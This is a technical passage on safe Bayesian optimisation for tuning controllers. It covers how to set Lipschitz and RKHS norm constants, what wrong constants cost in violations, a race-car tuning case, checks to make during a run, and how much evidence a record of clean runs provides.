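The original method, GoSafe, models the constraint as a function of both the setting and the starting state, which becomes impractical for systems with many state variables. GoSafeOpt, which Bhavya Sukhija and colleagues presented in 2022, avoids this by using a Lipschitz bound on how much the backup's margin changes with the state where it takes over. Suppose a backup has a certified margin of 0.5 from a recorded state, and the margin changes by at most 5 per unit of distance between states. The backup is then safe from any state within 0.1 of the recorded one. If the system can move up to 0.02 between two checks, the algorithm must switch to the backup before the distance exceeds 0.08. The researchers demonstrated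 GoSafeOpt on a robot arm too complex for GoSafe.

These certified balls lie in the space of states, whereas those of LoSBO lie in the space of settings. GoSafe can therefore cross a band of unsafe settings, even though no method can certify the settings beyond it in advance. The engineer must be able to measure the full state quickly and reliably, know how far the state can move between checks, and have a backup that can take over mid-run. The search can still miss a good setting, for example if a quadrotor's best manoeuvre passes through attitudes far from any recorded in a safe run. The backup will then interrupt the manoeuvre every time, even if it would have ended well.

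## Setting the constants and checking a run

Every safety guarantee so far depends on numbers that the engineer must supply before the first trial. If one is wrong, the program still runs and labels its trials as safe. The table lists what each safety proof needs besides a safe starting point.

| Method | Limit on how the constraints vary | Noise | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeLoBa | Lipschitz constant L | Sub-Gaussian parameter σ | Lower bound l on the constraint's slope near the limit |
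| LB-SGD | L and smoothness constant M | σ | l |
| SafeOpt | L and RKHS norm bound B | σ | Kernel |
| LoSBO, MCLoSBO | L | Hard bound E | None |

### Where the constants can come from

The starting point usually comes from an existing controller or a simulation, and it needs some safety margin. LoSBO can't certify any new points unless the first measurement shows a margin larger than E. ZeLoBa's proof requires a smoothed margin of at least 2Cη, so with C = 1/8, η can be at most four times that margin. If the starting point comes from a simulation, no measurement supports the safety of the first hardware trial.

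Noise is the easiest input to measure, because the engineer can repeat the safe start as often as the budget allows, but repeats do not give a hard bound. If the noise is independent and continuous, the next reading falls outside the range of the previous n with probability 2/(n + 1), which is about 10% after 20 repeats and 1% after 199. The noise may also be larger at other settings, for example where the controller starts to oscillate, so the engineer still needs the sensor's specification and some allowance for extra noise.

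Fiedler and colleagues suggest setting L from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation. Sometimes the physics is simple enough to calculate L directly. Suppose a cart accelerates from rest for 2 s, and the parameter is its acceleration, from 0 to 5 m/s². The peak speed then rises from 0 to 10 m/s, so L is 10 m/s per unit once the engineer rescales the parameter to run from 0 to 1. Such calculations quickly become hard when the system has feedback.

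Stenger and colleagues call bounding L "not trivial" and suggest using a simulation or a sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly the constraint responds to each parameter. If the slope along each parameter i never exceeds L_i in the range, then √(L_1² + … + L_d²) is a valid L. For three parameters with slopes of at most 4, this gives L ≈ 6.9. Measuring slopes only near the starting point is not enough, because the constraint may be steeper elsewhere.

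A simulator lets the engineer measure slopes over the whole range, including unsafe settings. A grid with 21 values for each of three parameters takes about 9,000 simulated runs, but it can still miss a steep stretch. If a constraint rises by 0.5 within a distance of 0.01, its slope there is 50, but the slope measured between two grid points 0.05 apart is only 10. Fiedler and colleagues multiplied the largest slope on their grid by 1.1 to allow for such errors. That is reasonable for smooth functions on a fine grid, but in this example it would leave L almost five times too small. The real machine also differs from the simulated one, which is a reason to increase L further.

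The slope bound l is harder to set because it describes the constraint near a limit that nobody wants to approach, so only a simulator can supply it. An implementation that measures the margin first and keeps every sample inside the certified ball does not need l for safety.

The RKHS norm bound B has no comparable source. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing the norm and found that, except in trivial cases, none turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number. An engineer can say that a peak deviation changes by at most 10 m over the range of a gain, but has no similar intuition for a norm of 10.

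### Why safe trials cannot supply them

Fitting the constants to a few cautious initial trials has two problems. The trials would already have to be safe, which is the circularity that Fiedler and colleagues object to. Even if they are safe, they come from the wrong part of the range.

Suppose a constraint equals −0.5 up to x = 0.4, then rises at a rate of 20 and reaches its limit of 0 at x = 0.425. Trials between 0.3 and 0.4 show no slope. An engineer who cautiously sets L = 1 on this evidence would certify every point up to x = 0.9 as safe.

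The example is artificial, but constraints often behave like this near instability. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* considers a system whose state is multiplied by a number a at every step. Over 100,000 steps, a starting offset of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 if a = 0.9999 and grows to about 22,000 if a = 1.0001. Safe trials come only from the stable side, where the final offset changes little with a.

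Methods for estimating L from data do exist, but their guarantees require samples from everywhere. The estimate in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) is valid after finitely many evaluations if these are spread uniformly over the whole domain. For the car, that would mean driving laps with random settings. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) also uses uniform samples. Its bound on the probability of a poor estimate is

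3·exp(−nκt^(2d−1)),

where n is the number of samples, t is the tolerance and κ is a constant that depends on d. At t = 0.1, going from one parameter to three multiplies the number of samples by 10,000, before any change in κ.

*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) explains why the difficulty is fundamental. L is the steepest slope over the entire space, so a sample that leaves out part of the space can give only a lower confidence bound. The paper suggests lowering the confidence level until the estimate tends to be too high. This may give a useful point estimate, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because the confidence level limits how often the bound exceeds L, but not how often it falls below L.

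### What wrong constants cost

Fiedler and colleagues measured the damage when they compared LoSBO with SafeOpt, using 10,000 runs on each of 100 random functions. The functions came from the RKHS of a squared-exponential kernel, and each had a norm of exactly 10. Performance in the table is on the earlier scale, where 0% is the safety threshold and 100% is the optimum.

| Algorithm | Could not start | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
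|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

The worst function matters more than the average here, because an engineer has only one function and does not know whether it is one on which SafeOpt is often unsafe. The researchers set the permitted failure probability to 1%, and SafeOpt's theorem guarantees at most that rate for every function with a norm of at most B. With B four times too small, the average failure rate was 0.859%, below the limit, but on one function more than one run in eight was unsafe.

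The heuristic β = 2 did worse still. Even the wrong bound of 2.5 makes β larger than 2.5, which gives wider confidence intervals than the heuristic. In a separate test with 100 random readings per data set, the intervals for β = 2 failed to contain the whole function 27% of the time on average, and this rate varied greatly between functions. Published implementations have used fixed β values of 2, 3 and 4.

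Overestimating the norm is safe, but doubling the correct value more than doubled the share of runs that could not start. So the engineer cannot simply pick a very large B, and Fiedler and colleagues add that nobody knows what "very large" would mean for this quantity.

LoSBO had no violations, but its proof already ruled them out because L was valid and E was twice the true noise bound. The result therefore confirms only that the program works. The experiment never tested LoSBO with a wrong constant, and an L four times too small would also be dangerous.

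The functions were also very smooth. For a harder test, the researchers used rougher functions from the RKHS of a Matérn-3/2 kernel. With correct settings, both LoSBO and SafeOpt performed slightly worse than before. Violations became common when SafeOpt's model used a length-scale four times too long, which implies a function that varies more slowly than the real one. The paper reports violations in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) on the worst function. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because the average cannot exceed the worst case. Both are around ten times the permitted rate.

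A length-scale five times too short reduced performance more than one four times too long. Replacing the Matérn kernel with a squared-exponential kernel of the same length-scale made almost no difference, so in these tests the length-scale mattered more than the type of kernel. We can't assume the same holds for functions with kinks, because functions in the Matérn-3/2 space have continuous derivatives and nobody has run the same experiment on a kinked constraint, for which no finite B is correct.

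Such errors also happen on hardware. Menn and colleagues cite a study that tuned a single parameter of an autonomous race car with safe Bayesian optimisation and reported some violations. They also cite two studies in which refitting the kernel's parameters during the run led SafeOpt-MC to break its limits.

### Estimating the RKHS norm from data

If B isn't known in advance, it may be possible to estimate it from the data. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) starts from the fact that exact readings give a lower bound on the true function's norm, which must be at least as large as the smallest norm of any function that passes through the readings. If the kernel equals 1 at zero distance, a single reading of 0.5 shows that the norm is at least 0.5. A reading of 0.3 at a second point, with a kernel value of 0.9 between the two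 points, raises this bound to about 0.61.

The lower bound rises towards the true norm as the readings become denser. Wenzel and his co-authors compute it on increasingly fine grids, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate to zero spacing. Their theory covers Matérn and similar kernels, but not the squared-exponential kernel. It assumes exact readings and safe access to the whole range, which a simulator can provide but a physical machine cannot. It also assumes that the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires.

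The method can also reveal when a non-smooth function lies outside the RKHS, because the lower bound then grows without limit as the grid gets finer. An engineer who sees this in a simulator knows that no value of B is valid for that kernel and can switch to a Lipschitz bound.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* attempts the harder task of estimating B from noisy readings during a safe run. After each trial, its algorithm generates 1,000 random functions from the RKHS that agree with the readings so far, up to noise, and computes their norms. It discards some of the largest norms as outliers (nearly 80 at most, with the paper's settings) and takes the largest of the rest as its estimate of B. A neural network supplies a second estimate, and the algorithm uses the larger of the two.

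If the true norm behaves like another draw from the distribution of the random norms, then, with 99% confidence, B is large enough with probability at least 90%. The confidence intervals hold with probability 99%, so the theorem guarantees a safe run with probability about 89%. A higher probability would require a larger B, which would make the search more cautious.

The approach relies most on its assumption about the distribution. The true function is fixed, not drawn from the computer's random generator. The researchers acknowledge this and describe their approach as essentially Bayesian, meaning that it puts a prior on the function. Instead of guessing a norm, the engineer has to assume that the constraint resembles a random sum of kernel bumps with coefficients between −1 and 1.

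The proof also keeps the smallest estimate found so far, on the grounds that an earlier valid estimate remains valid. This step looks doubtful, because the smaller of two bounds that each hold with probability 90% can fail more than 10% of the time. If the two were independent, it would hold only 81% of the time. Successive estimates share most of their data, so the actual drop in probability is probably much smaller.

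The estimate was too low for only two of 200 test functions. The conditions were favourable, because the test functions were generated in a similar way to the random ones and the readings came from across the range rather than from a safe region. The algorithm also improved simulated robot policies without violations, and tuned two gains of a real rotary pendulum over 30 trials, all safe. To avoid excessive caution, the algorithm estimates separate norms for small cubes around the trials, because the function is likely to be roughest in unsafe regions that the search never enters.

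The same researchers object that LoSBO's constants are also unknown, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. They are right about estimation, because data from part of the range give only lower bounds on either quantity. But L can also come from sources other than data, since it has physical units and engineers can check it against a simulator. It is also finite for a function with kinks.

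A Lipschitz bound is also a weaker assumption than a norm bound. Under a squared-exponential kernel with length-scale ℓ, any function with norm at most B has a Lipschitz constant of at most B/ℓ, so a known B also gives a valid L. In the experiment by Fiedler and colleagues, this L is about 71. The reverse does not hold, because |x| is Lipschitz but has no finite norm under this kernel.

Most recent work on surrogate methods still takes the norm as given. Tokmak and colleagues assume that it is known for the objective and every constraint. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a known bound on the norm of the difference between the true dynamics and a prior model. A good model makes that difference small, but someone still has to specify the bound.

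### The car study as a practical case

The car study shows how an engineer can settle these questions with a real machine and a small budget. The objective has two parts. The first is the sum of the absolute position and heading errors, averaged over the lap, and the second is the largest position error. Both parts can have kinks, as can the two constraints, which limit the worst value reached during a lap, so a Lipschitz bound is the right kind of assumption.

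Menn and colleagues estimated the constants for the simulations from a grid of points and knowledge of the domain. For the real car, they used expert knowledge and what they had learned from the simulations.

| | L for position error | L for yaw rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 10 | 3 |
| Car, one parameter | 4 | 1.5 |
| Car, three parameters | 10 | 1.5 |

The position constant is smaller with one parameter free, which makes sense because the constraint can then change in only one direction. The paper does not explain why the yaw-rate constant on the car is half the simulated one. This choice strongly affects how quickly the certified range can grow. With the simulation's noise bound of 0.1, a lap with a measured peak of 0.05 radians per second certifies a radius of 0.033 if L = 1.5, and 0.017 if L = 3. Fifteen such laps could push one edge of the certified range outwards by at most about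 0.5 if L = 1.5, and 0.25 if L = 3.

The first run started from a cautious setting of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and gained 70% in 15 laps. It covered nearly the whole safe range, and its best setting was close to the edge of that range. The researchers then chose a safe setting from this run as the starting point for all three parameters in the second run. The second run gained 28% in 13 laps, and neither run broke a limit.

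Flaws in the communication protocol corrupted some of the readings before they reached the optimiser, and the researchers recovered the correct values from the car's logs only afterwards. They conclude that the method was robust to the errors. The runs turned out well, but the theorem did not cover them, because a corrupted reading can be wrong by far more than E.

Suppose a lap peaks at 1.9 m but the optimiser receives 1.0 m. With L = 4 and E = 0.1, the optimiser would certify no new points from the true value, but it certifies a radius of 0.225 from the false one. At that distance, the peak could reach 2.8 m, which is above the 2 m limit.

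### What to check during a run

A simple test would catch many such errors, though passing it proves nothing about untried settings. If L and E are valid, any two readings of a constraint differ by at most L times the distance between the settings, plus 2E. Suppose a setting 0.05 away had given a reading of 1.8 m. The two readings may then differ by at most 4 × 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.4 m, but they differ by 0.8 m. Either a constant is too small or a reading is false, and the program should stop expanding the safe set until the engineer knows which.

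Surrogate methods allow similar tests. If a reading falls outside the model's confidence interval by more than the noise can explain, B or the kernel is wrong. If readings are exact, the engineer can also compute the lower bound on the norm after every trial. A value above B proves that B is too small.

The log should contain the margin at every trial, not only at the iterates. With 7 directions per step, as Usmanova and colleagues used, seven out of eight settings the machine runs are sampled points, which are riskier than the iterates. An iterate may have a margin of 0.05 while a point sampled at the edge of its certified ball has none. It also helps to record which earlier trial certified each new one, so that an engineer who later discards a false reading can find every trial that depended on it.

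Noise makes some entries ambiguous. With E = 0.1, a measured peak of up to 1.9 m means the lap was safe, and one above 2.1 m means there was a violation. With a peak between those values, the lap could have been either safe or unsafe. Anyone reporting "no violations" should specify whether they mean that no reading was above the limit or that every reading was low enough to rule out a violation.

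A run can also fail because the safe set stops growing too early. This looks much like convergence, since the trials cluster and the score stops improving, but the margins help to distinguish the two. If the trials at the edge of the set have margins close to E, the search has come as near to the limit as its noise bound allows. If they have large margins and the set still does not grow, the constants are probably too cautious or the grid too coarse. For example, with L = 100 and E = 0.1, a measured margin of 0.5 certifies a radius of 0.004, which adds no points on a grid with a spacing of 0.01.

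In a barrier method, the corresponding sign is a certified margin that keeps shrinking.

Refining the grid is a harmless way to fix a stall, but lowering L or β until the search moves again is harmless only if new evidence supports the lower value. The stall itself is not evidence of how steep the constraint is.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose n independent runs show no violation. The largest violation rate p that is still compatible with this at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

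p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is about 3/n when n is large.

| Clean runs | Violation rate not excluded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

The two runs on the car are therefore weak evidence of its safety on their own. Counting the 28 laps instead would give about 10%, but the laps are not independent, since the algorithm chooses each one based on those before it. The case for the car's safety rests on the constants, which nothing in the record contradicted.

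The experiment on wrong constants shows how easily a bad setting can pass a short test. Over 20 runs, each on a new random function of the same kind, SafeOpt with B four times too small would have about an 84% chance of no violations, and the heuristic β = 2 would have about a 45% chance. Even the 100 violation-free runs per version in the car simulations are compatible with a violation rate of up to 3% for both MCLoSBO and SafeOpt-MC.

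How far the results generalise depends on what varies between runs. A million runs on 100 functions provide a lot of information about those functions, but for predicting performance on a new function of the same kind, the relevant sample size is 100. Similarly, runs on one car with one set of tyres do not test another car.

The report of a run should state which constants the engineer chose beforehand and which came from earlier attempts. The unicycle simulation used an L found by trial, and the experiments with ZO-LBPG used a smoothness constant measured along the runs. Both choices are legitimate in simulation, but the results show how a method behaves once someone has found good constants. Fiedler and colleagues likewise argue that tuning β by trial and error and then running SafeOpt amounts to a different algorithm, one that includes the tuning runs.

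Choosing constants by their test results also weakens the statistics. Suppose an engineer tries five values of L, all with a true violation rate of 14%, and keeps one that gives 20 clean runs. Each value has a 5% chance of giving 20 clean runs, but the chance that at least one does is about 23%. The 14% bound applies only to fresh runs made after the engineer has fixed the constants. On hardware, fresh runs cannot undo damage from violations during tuning.
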